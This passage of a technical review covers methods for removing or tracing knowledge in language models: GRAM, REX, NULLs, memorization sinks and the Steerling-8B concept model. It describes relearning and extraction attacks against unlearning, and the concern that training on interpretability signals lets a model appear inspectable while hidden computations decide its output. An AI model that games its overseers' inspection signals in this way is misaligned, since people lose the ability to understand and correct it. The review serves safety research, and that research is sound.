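GRAM and LoRA also differed in two further tests. In the first, Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules at once. GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all the modules on. Adding up four LoRA adapters made the model worse at everything, probably because the adapters had trained separately and their sum overshot the right answer. But GRAM's modules rarely or never trained together either, and the researchers say they have no clear explanation for why they combine better. In principle, one training run with four modules provides all 16 combinations, though this test covered only two.

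In the second test, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general, so their base models learned from any virology in it. GRAM switched on every module for unlabeled text and trained all of its parameters. Its compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text it scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering. They attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

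Missing labels are a problem for data filtering. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of its target text but discards over 8% of the training data, and more than half of what it discards is harmless. A developer could keep more useful text by making the filter less strict, but more hazardous text would get through.

Filtering individual tokens could keep more of the useful training data. The model still reads the whole document, but the loss leaves out the chosen tokens, much as Feldman and colleagues left out marked facts. A travel article with one paragraph on viruses could then stay in the training data, with only that paragraph left out of the loss. However, token labels are harder to get right than document labels, and a token left out of the loss can still influence how the model predicts later ones. None of the three teams compared its method with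 this kind of filtering. Cloud and colleagues removed whole stories, Shilov and colleagues whole articles, and Roland and colleagues whole datasets.

The test with half the labels may also overstate GRAM's performance, because the researchers removed the labels at random. A real classifier would be more likely to miss text that looks unusual, such as a discussion of viruses in everyday language. A module that had learned only from research papers might absorb less of such text. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

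### What GRAM leaves unsolved

These models only continue text. Nobody has worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation. BAR's developers had to change the attention layers to get any benefit from reinforcement learning. In GRAM those layers are shared, so a similar stage of training could spread a module's knowledge into the rest of the model. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not applied the method to any production model.

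The experiments also measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Some subjects may overlap too much for any method to separate. If general biology covers most of what a dangerous task requires, a virology module can hold only the rest.

A capable model might also work out for itself what its developers removed. Roland and colleagues posted their summary on the forum LessWrong, where one question in the discussion was whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning and re-derive missing knowledge. The reply was that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both methods remain useful. If someone gives a model a large amount of virology text so that it can reason out how to make a weapon, a company running the model can see that text and intervene. Supplying and processing that text also takes more computation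 than asking a model that already knows the answer.

The first half of this reply works only when the company runs the model, not when people have downloaded the weights, and Roland and colleagues propose GRAM for both situations. The second half is correct, but the extra effort shrinks as models get better at reasoning, and nobody has measured it for GRAM. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and recommend using it as one of several defenses.

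### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Gradient routing, selective gradient masking and GRAM all require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) adapted the approach to already trained MoE models with a method called REX. They tested it on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in three models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

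REX first counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every MoE layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two counts and weakens the originals. Further training then steers hazardous text toward the copies. General text can pass only through the original experts, and only general text can change them, so their hazardous knowledge fades. In four of the six tests, the researchers left the copies unchanged. The original model had already learned the hazardous knowledge, so the copies only needed to preserve it.

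Deleting the copies removed only part of the knowledge, so the researchers then applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's internal vectors for hazardous text in a random direction. The table shows Qwen3.5's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions and on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
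|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| The same RMU step on the original model | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same, with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

The last row is the best evidence that the new experts hold the knowledge, since putting them back restored almost all of it. In another of the models, deleting the same number of original experts at random had almost no effect on the hazardous biology score. Jin and colleagues report that deletion lowers MMLU by less than three points, which is the difference between the last two rows. The loss from the original model is 5.2 points, much of it in biology and health. The unlearning step alone also accounts for most of the drop in the hazardous biology score.

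REX's advantage is clearer after further training. The researchers fine-tuned several versions on ordinary instruction data with the life sciences removed. With only the RMU step applied, the original model's score rose from 41.6 back up to 78.8. For REX, they put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model, and deleted the experts again before release, which left the score at 42.8. The experts apparently absorbed much of the hazardous knowledge that fine-tuning would otherwise have revived elsewhere in the model.

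Someone who downloads the public version can't repeat that procedure, because the new experts are missing. When the researchers fine-tuned the model without them, its score rose from 32.4 to 63.0, even though the fine-tuning data contained no life sciences. For hazardous cybersecurity, the same fine-tuning raised the score only from 28.2 to 35.9, compared with the original model's 57.6.

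## NULLs: one removable mask for each document

A GRAM module covers a whole subject and a FlexOlmo expert covers a whole archive, so neither suits a novelist who wants a single book removed. Giving every document its own module would make the model enormous, with millions of modules, and a module trained on one encyclopedia article would learn very little. A model learns grammar, common knowledge and reasoning by training on many documents together, which requires the shared weights that make removal hard.

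*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) proposes a way around this conflict. In this design, called NULLs, every document trains the same shared neurons, plus a small set of neurons that a mask selects for that document from a common pool. The model's operator can remove a document by no longer using its mask. The researchers tested this on about six million Wikipedia articles, each of which can be switched off separately.

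The NULLs paper says that giving each source its own module prevents joint learning. That claim is too strong for FlexOlmo, because its experts all build on the same public model.

### Memorization sinks

The pool of neurons comes from *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), an earlier project with the different aim of stopping models from memorizing texts that occur many times in the training data. The researchers first tried to remove such texts after training. They trained a model with 344 million weights on children's stories, 100 of which appeared 128 times each, then searched for the neurons responsible for the repeated stories and switched them off. One search method worked well when the repeated material was strings of random tokens, but with ordinary stories it removed much less and did more damage to the model.

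Ghosal and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this, for a simplified two-layer network. Such a network could store a memorized text in its own direction, which would be easy to delete, but gradient descent favors the solution with the smallest overall weights. Small changes to directions already used for general knowledge add less to the total size of the weights than one large new direction would.

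Strict gradient masking, which lets repeated texts change only reserved neurons, also failed to solve the problem. The general neurons learned less because they never trained on the repeated stories. They also came to rely on the reserved neurons, which were active during training, so deleting the reserved neurons made the model worse at new stories too.

With memorization sinks, every text trains the shared neurons, while each of the remaining neurons, the sinks, runs on only some texts. In the experiment with children's stories, 70% of the neurons were shared, and each story used its own fixed 30% of the sinks. Because the set of sinks changed from story to story, the shared neurons had little chance to rely on any one set.

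After training, the researchers deleted all the sinks. The model's loss on the repeated stories rose from almost zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deletion closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The researchers could not remove only one owner's texts, because nothing linked a set of sinks to the owner of a text.

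### How NULLs assigns neurons to an article

NULLs makes that connection through the source's name. In the Wikipedia model, each block's feed-forward network has 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. A pseudo-random number generator takes the article's title as its starting value, or seed, and picks 100 sinks. The same title always gives the same 100, so nobody has to store the masks. If h is the list of the neurons' outputs and m is the mask for source s, the network computes

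y = W(h ⊙ m),

where W is the output matrix and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The mask has a 1 for each shared neuron and each of the article's 100 sinks, and a 0 for everything else. The attention layers stay as they are and train on every article.

Giving each of six million articles its own 100 neurons would take 600 million neurons per block. If the masks can overlap, 8,000 sinks allow about 10²³² different masks of 100 sinks each. Each sink then belongs to the masks of about 75,000 articles, or one in 80.

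Facts settle in the sinks without anyone assigning them there, because other articles interfere less with a sink than with a shared neuron. Suppose only one article states a certain fact, and the model's score for that fact is c + s, where c is a shared weight and s is a sink weight. The correct score is 10. Training on the article raises both weights by the same amount until the score is correct. Before the model trains on that article again, training on other articles erases 80% of c. The sink is active for only one in 80 of those articles, so s loses about 2%.

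| Pass through the data | c after the article | s after the article | c before the next pass | s before the next pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 3.05 | 6.95 | 0.61 | 6.81 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 8.10 | 0.38 | 7.94 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 9.56 | 0.09 | 9.36 |

As s approaches 10, the error shrinks, leaving less for c to learn. But when thousands of articles state the same fact, each one raises c again before it has faded much, while their masks spread the remaining updates over many different sinks. Common knowledge therefore collects in the shared neurons. Random masks help because if all chemistry articles used the same sinks, those sinks would learn chemistry in general.

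### Ignoring a mask and deleting its neurons

Two articles have on average 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 sinks per block in common. If an article uses the same mask in every block, as in the larger tests of memorization sinks, the overlap with other articles looks like this:

| Sinks in common, per block | Share of other articles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 or more | 13% |

This matters little if the company running the model never applies the article's mask, because no weights change and every other article keeps all its sinks. However, the weights still hold what the model learned from the article, and anyone who has them and knows the title can regenerate the mask.

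For a downloadable model, the company would have to set the weights of the article's 100 sinks to zero. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. Zeroing them would affect 72% of the other articles, or about 4.3 million, but most would lose only one or two of their 100 sinks in each block, so a single deletion would probably do little harm.

But the harm would add up quickly. After n deletions, the average remaining article has lost a fraction 1 − (79/80)ⁿ of its sinks, which is 12% after 10 deletions, half after 55 and 72% after 100. A publisher with a few hundred requests would need a much larger pool, or would have to keep the weights private and rely on ignoring masks.

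Even a permanently deleted article may leave something behind, because it also trained the shared neurons and the attention layers, so NULLs does not offer the exact removal that FlexOlmo does with an untuned router. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) achieve exact removal with one mask per source, but only for fine-tuning data. They fine-tune a separate copy of a model on each source and add up the changes in the weights. Before training, they draw a random sign for every weight, and a source may move that weight only in the direction of its sign. The weights a source moves form its mask, which later selects the parts of the merged model that matter for that source.

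To remove a source, Kuo and colleagues repeat its fine-tuning exactly, subtract the resulting changes from the total and discard the mask. Since no source's training depended on any other's, the result is the model they would have built without it. They merged up to 2,500 sources. But each mask takes one bit per weight, or 1/32 of the space of a model with 32-bit weights, so masks for six million articles would take as much space as 187,500 copies of the model. What the model learns from one source also can't help it learn from another, and NULLs is meant to allow both this sharing and the removal of individual sources.

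### One article out of six million

For the main test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with one billion weights on Wikipedia, going through the whole encyclopedia seven times. They took factual sentences from the articles and had GPT-5 turn each into a fill-in-the-blank question with a set of plausible wrong answers. Their measure, the truth ratio, compares the probability of the correct answer a with the average for the wrong answers b:

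truth ratio = P(a | question)^(1/|a|) / average of P(b | question)^(1/|b|).

|a| and |b| are the numbers of tokens in the answers, and taking the root stops long answers from scoring lower because of their length. For example, if a correct answer of two tokens has a probability of 0.16, its adjusted probability is 0.4. If the wrong answers average 0.1, the truth ratio is 4. The researchers count a fact as known when the ratio is above 1. This is a lenient standard, since the correct answer only has to score higher than the average wrong answer, not the most probable one.

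They then switched off an article's sinks and switched on those of the most similar other article, and compared the result with a model retrained without the article. They sorted the facts into three groups:

| Facts | How the researchers identified them | Truth ratio with the article's sinks off |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only this article states them, and the retrained model gets them wrong | Falls sharply, as in the retrained model |
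| Inferred | Only this article states them, but the retrained model gets them right | Stays up, as in the retrained model |
| Shared | Several articles state them | Stays up, as in the retrained model |

An inferred fact might be that a politician from Lyon spoke French. A removal method that erased such facts would be going too far, as with a score of zero in MUSE. The retrained model's answers determined which facts count as unique and which as inferred, so its scores on those two groups are no surprise. The evidence comes from the NULLs model, which played no part in the sorting but still lost the unique facts and kept the inferred ones.

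When the researchers applied gradient ascent or NPO to a single article, for up to five passes, the model lost knowledge from similar articles about as fast as knowledge from the article itself.

Further tests on a quarter of Wikipedia support the interference explanation. When Ghosal and colleagues shrank the pool so that masks overlapped more, the model remembered fewer article-specific facts, and slightly more of what it did remember leaked into the shared neurons. When they raised the number of sinks per article from 50 to 250 while keeping the overlap the same, the average truth ratio rose from about 1 to about 5.8. The number of sinks had no consistent effect on how well removal worked.

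Seven passes probably stored more in the sinks than ordinary pre-training would, since a typical web page may appear only once. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single appearance. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier Ai2 model, with 7,814 documents inserted, and compared the result with Ai2's own run on otherwise identical data. One appearance of a new document made its tokens about 2% more probable on average. For scientific papers that appeared up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of appearances. NULLs has not yet been shown to isolate what a model learns from seeing an article once.

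### Removing the Harry Potter novels

To test a much larger source, Ghosal and colleagues trained a second model with one billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter novels. A program sorted the web pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning, each with its own mask, and the novels formed one more cluster. The retraining baseline was a model of the same size trained on the web text alone.

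With the novels' sinks off, the model matched the retrained model in its loss on the books and its truth ratio on 200 questions about them. Given most of the first novel's opening sentence, it continued with rather garbled prose about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime when the sinks were on, and wrote about a city council meeting when they were off.

Two attacks tested whether the novels were still in the model but hidden. In the first, a program searched for short, odd-looking prompts that would make the model reproduce a passage. The score is the length of the passage divided by the length of the shortest prompt that works, so a 40-token passage that needs a 10-token prompt scores 4. With the sinks off, NULLs scored about the same as the retrained model.

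In the other attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on part of the novels and measured the loss on a different part. If a model has only suppressed the books, a little training should bring the rest back quickly. In an ordinary model treated with NPO, fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 10 steps. The NULLs model relearned the novels at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them.

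This is much stronger evidence of removal than a refusal to recite would be. But the sinks stayed off during both attacks, so the results apply only while a company controls the masks.

### What joint learning preserves

If the design had only isolated the articles, the model should have been worse at general tasks. Ghosal and colleagues compared it with an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights:

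| Test | NULLs | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science | 0.428 | 0.434 |
| WinoGrande, resolving pronouns | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 0.643 | 0.645 |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.639 | 0.631 |
| Average | 0.560 | 0.555 |

All the differences are small enough to be chance, except perhaps the one on WinoGrande. The two models also recalled article-specific facts about equally well. However, both models did badly on these tests, which are easy. WinoGrande offers two choices, so guessing scores 0.5. The comparison shows no loss of performance at this size, but it can't show whether masks would weaken reasoning or coding in a larger model, which the researchers did not test. They also did not compare NULLs with FlexOlmo or gradient routing.

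### Choosing the right mask

During training, the program has the title of every article, but a user's question comes without one. In the main results, the researchers supplied the correct title when they tested the model's knowledge. They therefore skipped the step of identifying the title from the question, which any real system would need.

Ghosal and colleagues do describe how such a system could work. It would average the model's internal vectors over each source's text, store one average per source, compare these averages with the vector for the user's prompt, and run the mask of the closest source. This resembles searching a datastore, with trained neurons in place of stored passages, and it can go wrong in the same way. If the search picks the wrong source, the model may fail to answer a question whose answer it has learned. Only one source's mask can run at a time, so a question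 that needs one unique fact from each of two sources would be a problem even if the search worked perfectly. They leave such questions to future work.

It is also unclear how to turn a NULLs model into an assistant. Instruction examples do not come from a Wikipedia article, so a developer would have to decide which sinks run while the model trains on them. If an example leads the model to use a fact stored in a running sink, the shared neurons might learn that fact too. Post-training is unlikely to remove such traces by accident. When Banaei and colleagues put both versions of OLMo 2 through Ai2's full post-training recipe, 89% of the inserted documents' average effect remained. Ghosal and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to preserve the separation, but have not tried it.

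### When a request does not match a source

A developer also has to decide before training what counts as a source. If each article gets one mask, nobody can later remove a single paragraph, and if each publisher gets one, a novelist's work can't be removed without also removing the publisher's other books.

Even a well-chosen unit may not match a real removal request, because parts of the same text can appear in many documents. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a mid-training dataset for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up". Exact matches of 25 words covered 56% of the song, and matches of five words covered 94%, spread over at least 147 documents. They also found lines from the song in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a sandwich review.

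This is a serious problem for NULLs, because the mechanism that keeps common knowledge in the shared neurons treats a popular song the same way. If 147 documents with 147 different masks contain the same chorus, the shared neurons should learn it, and switching off any one mask would change little. Zeroing the sinks of all 147 would remove 84% of the pool and might still leave the chorus in place. Experiments with memorization sinks suggest the same problem. When Ghosal and colleagues gave some repetitions of a story the wrong label, the sinks still isolated the story with 10% of the labels wrong, but did so much less well with 50% wrong.

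A developer could give every copy of a song the same label, but would have to find the copies before training and foresee that someone would want the song removed. Choosing the right documents is also difficult when unlearning after training. When Jha and colleagues used an ordinary text search to choose the documents for an unlearning algorithm, the number of passages that models could reproduce fell by 21% on average for the songs and books in the request, and by 23% for works that nobody had asked to remove.

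### Tracing an answer by switching a source off

Ghosal and colleagues propose a second use for the masks, which is data attribution. If switching off a source's sinks has nearly the same effect as retraining without the source, comparing the model's output with the sinks on and off should show how much that source contributed. For an answer y to a prompt x, the influence of source s would be

log P(y | x, mask of s) − log P(y | x, mask of t),

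where t is the most similar other source. If the answer has a probability of 0.4 with the mask of s and 0.1 with the mask of t, the influence is 1.39.

Estimating the effects of sources with NULLs would take far less computation than retraining. *LoRIF* (2026), a study of attribution methods, measured the true effect of leaving out each of 50 training examples from GPT2-small, a model with about 124 million weights. Because training is partly random, the study had to repeat every comparison from 50 starting points, for a total of 2,550 training runs. With NULLs, someone could estimate the effects of 50 sources on an answer by running one trained model up to 100 times.

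The researchers have not shown that these estimates would be reliable. The result depends on the source chosen for comparison. If a different neighbor gave the answer a probability of 0.2, the influence of s would drop to 0.69. The comparison also measures only what is in the sinks, so it misses whatever the shared neurons learned from a source.

That omission matters most for facts with many sources, which are difficult for existing methods too. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents that stated them. TRAK, a widely used method, found about 90% of the documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. NULLs might give each of those 50 documents an influence near zero. This would correctly predict what would happen if one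 of them were missing, but it would be useless for dividing a payment among their owners.

An attribution method that agrees with retraining on average also may not agree for each document. Banaei and colleagues had an almost ideal comparison, a second model that differed only in the inserted documents. They found a clear average effect, but individual documents varied so much that a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents detected only 3.8% of those inserted once. Scientific papers that they had not inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. An attribution method has to separate a document's own contribution from that of its field, and comparing the document with a similar source may help.

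The usual way to check an attribution method is to retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and see whether the method predicts how the outputs change. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much randomness in training distorts this check. If λ is the variance due to randomness divided by the variance due to the data, and each subset gets R training runs, then

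measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

For an image classifier, λ was typically 3.43, so a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 it was 0.39, so the problem is much milder. Vary and colleagues estimated the randomness and corrected for it, matching the accuracy of the standard five-run check with two to five times fewer training runs. This makes such a check more practical for small models, but nobody has yet run it on NULLs.

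Even if switching sinks off proves to be a reliable method of attribution, it will identify a document without explaining how the model used it, because the neurons that a mask selects have no stated meaning.

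## Steerling-8B: a model built around named concepts

Guide Labs, a startup in San Francisco, divides its language model by meaning instead of by data. Steerling-8B has named parts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Risk and Danger", that contribute to the score of every token it might write. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February post in which Guide Labs released the model, says users can trace the model's output to the prompt, to concepts they understand and to the training data. In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) described Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

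Almost all the measurements of Steerling-8B come from its developer, Guide Labs, mainly from its June 2026 technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

### From concept bottlenecks to language

The design extends concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020. Such a classifier might first estimate whether a bird has a yellow breast, a hooked beak and webbed feet, then predict the species from those estimates alone. A person can read the estimates, correct one and see whether the prediction changes.

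Because a language model has to cover many subjects, Steerling has 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones that form during training. Guide Labs calls the unnamed ones discovered concepts.

Steerling also generates text differently from the models in earlier sections, which produce one token at a time from left to right. In training, a program replaces some of the tokens with a special mask token, and the model predicts the originals. To generate text, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and fills in the positions where it is most confident, repeating until the block is complete. Guide Labs chose this method partly because a concept usually spans several words. The mask also serves as a learned representation of missing information, so a program can estimate how much a word in the prompt mattered by moving gradually from the mask to the word and adding up the effect on the output.

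### How concepts add up to a score

After its last layer, a transformer has a vector h for each position. An ordinary model turns h directly into a score for every token. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε,

where k comes from the named concepts, u from the discovered concepts, and ε is whatever remains. Each concept i has a vector vᵢ, and a small network gives it an activation aᵢ between 0 and 1. If oᵧ is the output layer's vector for token y, the concept adds

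aᵢ (vᵢ · oᵧ)

to that token's score, a formula that Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, set out before the release. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

Suppose the model has to continue "She put her savings into", and only three concepts are active. The numbers are invented, and "match" stands for vᵢ · oᵧ.

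| Concept | Activation | Match with "stocks" | Adds to "stocks" | Match with "jars" | Adds to "jars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Risk | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Household storage | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Score | | | 3.9 | | 1.2 |

If these were the only two possible words, "stocks" would have a probability of 94%. Setting the activation of "Investing" to zero lowers the score of "stocks" to 0.3 and its probability to 14%.

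The score of "jars" also rises, from 1.2 to 2.1, because the investing concept had been lowering it. Guide Labs saw the same side effect when it subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, and unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. To avoid this, it subtracts a concept's contribution only from tokens whose scores the concept raises. In the example, "jars" would stay at 1.2 and "stocks" would have a probability of 29%.

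The sum is exact, but it describes only the last step. The model computes the activation of 0.9 for "Investing" with 32 ordinary transformer layers, which are no easier to interpret than those of any other model. Guide Labs acknowledges this and does not claim that a person can understand the whole model.

### Where the names come from

Guide Labs used a system called Atlas to build the list of concepts before training Steerling. A language model tagged 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups. The language model named the rest, and further steps merged near-duplicates. Most of the concepts are topics, but the list also includes about 80 for tone and a few dozen for references to demographic groups. A smaller model then assigned concepts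 to the 11 billion passages in the training data.

Since a machine chose both the groups and their names, the names might sound sensible without meaning much. To check this, Guide Labs showed people only the words that were unusually common in the passages for each of 100 concepts. People recognized a clear concept in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing where the names came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

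That is good evidence that the names suit the groups, but the labels on individual passages fit less well. A language model rated them 2.94 on average, on a scale where 3 means the concept is moderately present and 2 means the connection is slight. These ratings may be somewhat low, since people scored about 0.4 points higher than the model in earlier checks. Even so, many of the labels that Steerling learned from described the text only loosely.

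### Training the model to use the concepts

The training program minimizes the sum of four losses. The first measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens. The second compares the named concepts' activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the program computes the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ),

where aₜ is the concept's activation at token t. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One strong activation is enough, and the model has to learn for itself which token deserves it.

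The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out of h. The fourth penalizes correlation between the named and discovered parts, to discourage them from storing the same information. This penalty detects only linear relationships. For example, if one quantity takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and another is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second. Guide Labs considers a linear measure appropriate because the output layer is also linear.

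To keep each activation close to its label, the training program also replaced the predicted activations with the correct labels about half the time for much of pre-training. In a smaller test model, phasing out this substitution early did not reduce general ability, but the concepts matched their names much less well. Guide Labs measures this match by listing the tokens that a concept promotes most strongly and having a language model rate how well they fit the concept's name. The score was about 3.7 out of 5 with the substitution and 2.6 without it.

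### Does the information pass through the names?

*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the main objection, which is that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even though the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. The model may learn to produce a reassuring signal while other computations determine its output.

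The named concepts in Steerling have some causal effect, since changing an activation after the split changes the scores. But the exactness of the split is no evidence that they matter much. The remainder ε is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts contain. For example, an entry of h with the value 10 might consist of 3 from named concepts, 5 from discovered concepts and a remainder of 2. If faulty concept networks gave −4 and 1 instead, the remainder would become 13, so the total would still be 10 and the model would make the same prediction.

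The design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had no remainder, so every prediction had to pass through a concept. Guide Labs later tried this in a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, leveled off at about 31%, versus 36% with the remainder. Guide Labs therefore kept the remainder in Steerling, but weakened it at random during training so that the model would not depend on it too heavily.

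The company's main evidence that the concepts do most of the work is a measure called concept contribution:

(|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |remainder|),

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score. The average was 87.6% in the finished model. This is not the share that passes through named concepts, because it counts the discovered ones too, and Guide Labs gives no separate figure for the named ones. Contributions of 8.3 from named concepts, 0.5 from discovered concepts and 1.2 from the remainder give 88%. So do contributions of 0.5, 8.3 and 1.2, although named concepts then explain very little.

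Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. If named concepts add 5 to a score, discovered concepts subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 91%, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score equals the remainder. There is no evidence that this happens often in Steerling, but the average can't rule it out.

People can understand some of the discovered concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. But as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, someone has to work out what each discovered concept means after training, and there are three times as many discovered concepts as named ones.

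A named concept can also encode information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call concept leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to a score would be correct, but its name would be misleading. The first loss rewards this extra information whenever it helps predict text. Substituting the correct labels counteracts this, but the program phased out the substitution during mid-training so the model would learn to work without labels. The loss on the labels remained for ordinary training.

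Several tests could show how serious these problems are:

- Run the model with only its named concepts and measure how well it still predicts text.
- Replace the activations with correct labels. A large drop in performance would suggest that the activations carried more than their names imply, though it could also mean that their exact strengths matter.
- Train a classifier to guess something unrelated, such as gender, from the activation of "sports".
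- Suppress a random sample of concepts one at a time, and check that the model loses each subject and little else.

The technical report does not include results for these tests. The closest evidence, in the February post, is less specific. When Guide Labs removed the remainder from the finished model but left the discovered concepts on, scores on several benchmarks changed little, which suggests that the model does not rely mainly on the remainder for those tasks. The post also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text, which shows that the activations follow the labels but not that the model depends on the named concepts.

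The match between concepts and words is better evidence. None of the four losses directly connects a concept to particular words, but the match scored 3.73 out of 5 after pre-training. The finished model's 3.77 is less informative, because mid-training included a step that explicitly trained the model to associate concepts with related words.

### Suppressing and amplifying concepts

Guide Labs also steers the model by adding a concept's vector in earlier layers, before the split. For each of 72 concepts, a language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared and from 0 to 2 on how well the text read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

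| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pre-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The first three rows are for the model before mid-training. At that stage, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. The researchers link this problem to less common concepts. Building the concepts into the model had not made it respond to them reliably. Guide Labs added short training phases in which the model practiced responding to an injected concept. Steering then expressed concepts more strongly than a written description had, but with lower quality, so the combined scores are almost equal.

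Another weakness of steering in earlier layers is that the remaining layers can process the added vector in complicated ways. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steered ordinary language models toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each produced their own behavior, but their sum produced an unrelated one. Hewitt did not test Steerling, whose final sum is linear by design but whose earlier layers are not linear.

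Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applies both kinds of control to harmful requests. On prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects, the rate of harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, which the company says was better than fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples. The method suppresses concepts active in a harmful answer, and can also copy the activation pattern of "I cannot help with that" onto the model. Copying a refusal can stop an answer without identifying any concept that caused it. The post does not give separate results for the two techniques or the rate at which the controlled model refuses harmless requests. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so it is a form of suppression, unlike the deletion of a GRAM module.

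*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, replaced Steerling's activations with chosen values and also tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model. It concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors. The study describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs' classification puts only 8% of them under medicine. The result gives reason to doubt that readable concepts make errors easy to fix. It doesn't settle whether information bypasses the named concepts, because a concept can be readable and influential without causing a particular mistake.

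### Performance and scale

Guide Labs reports that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average score of similar-sized models trained with two to 16 times as much computation. The compared models date from 2023 to early 2025. The last column excludes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Training computation | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
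| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

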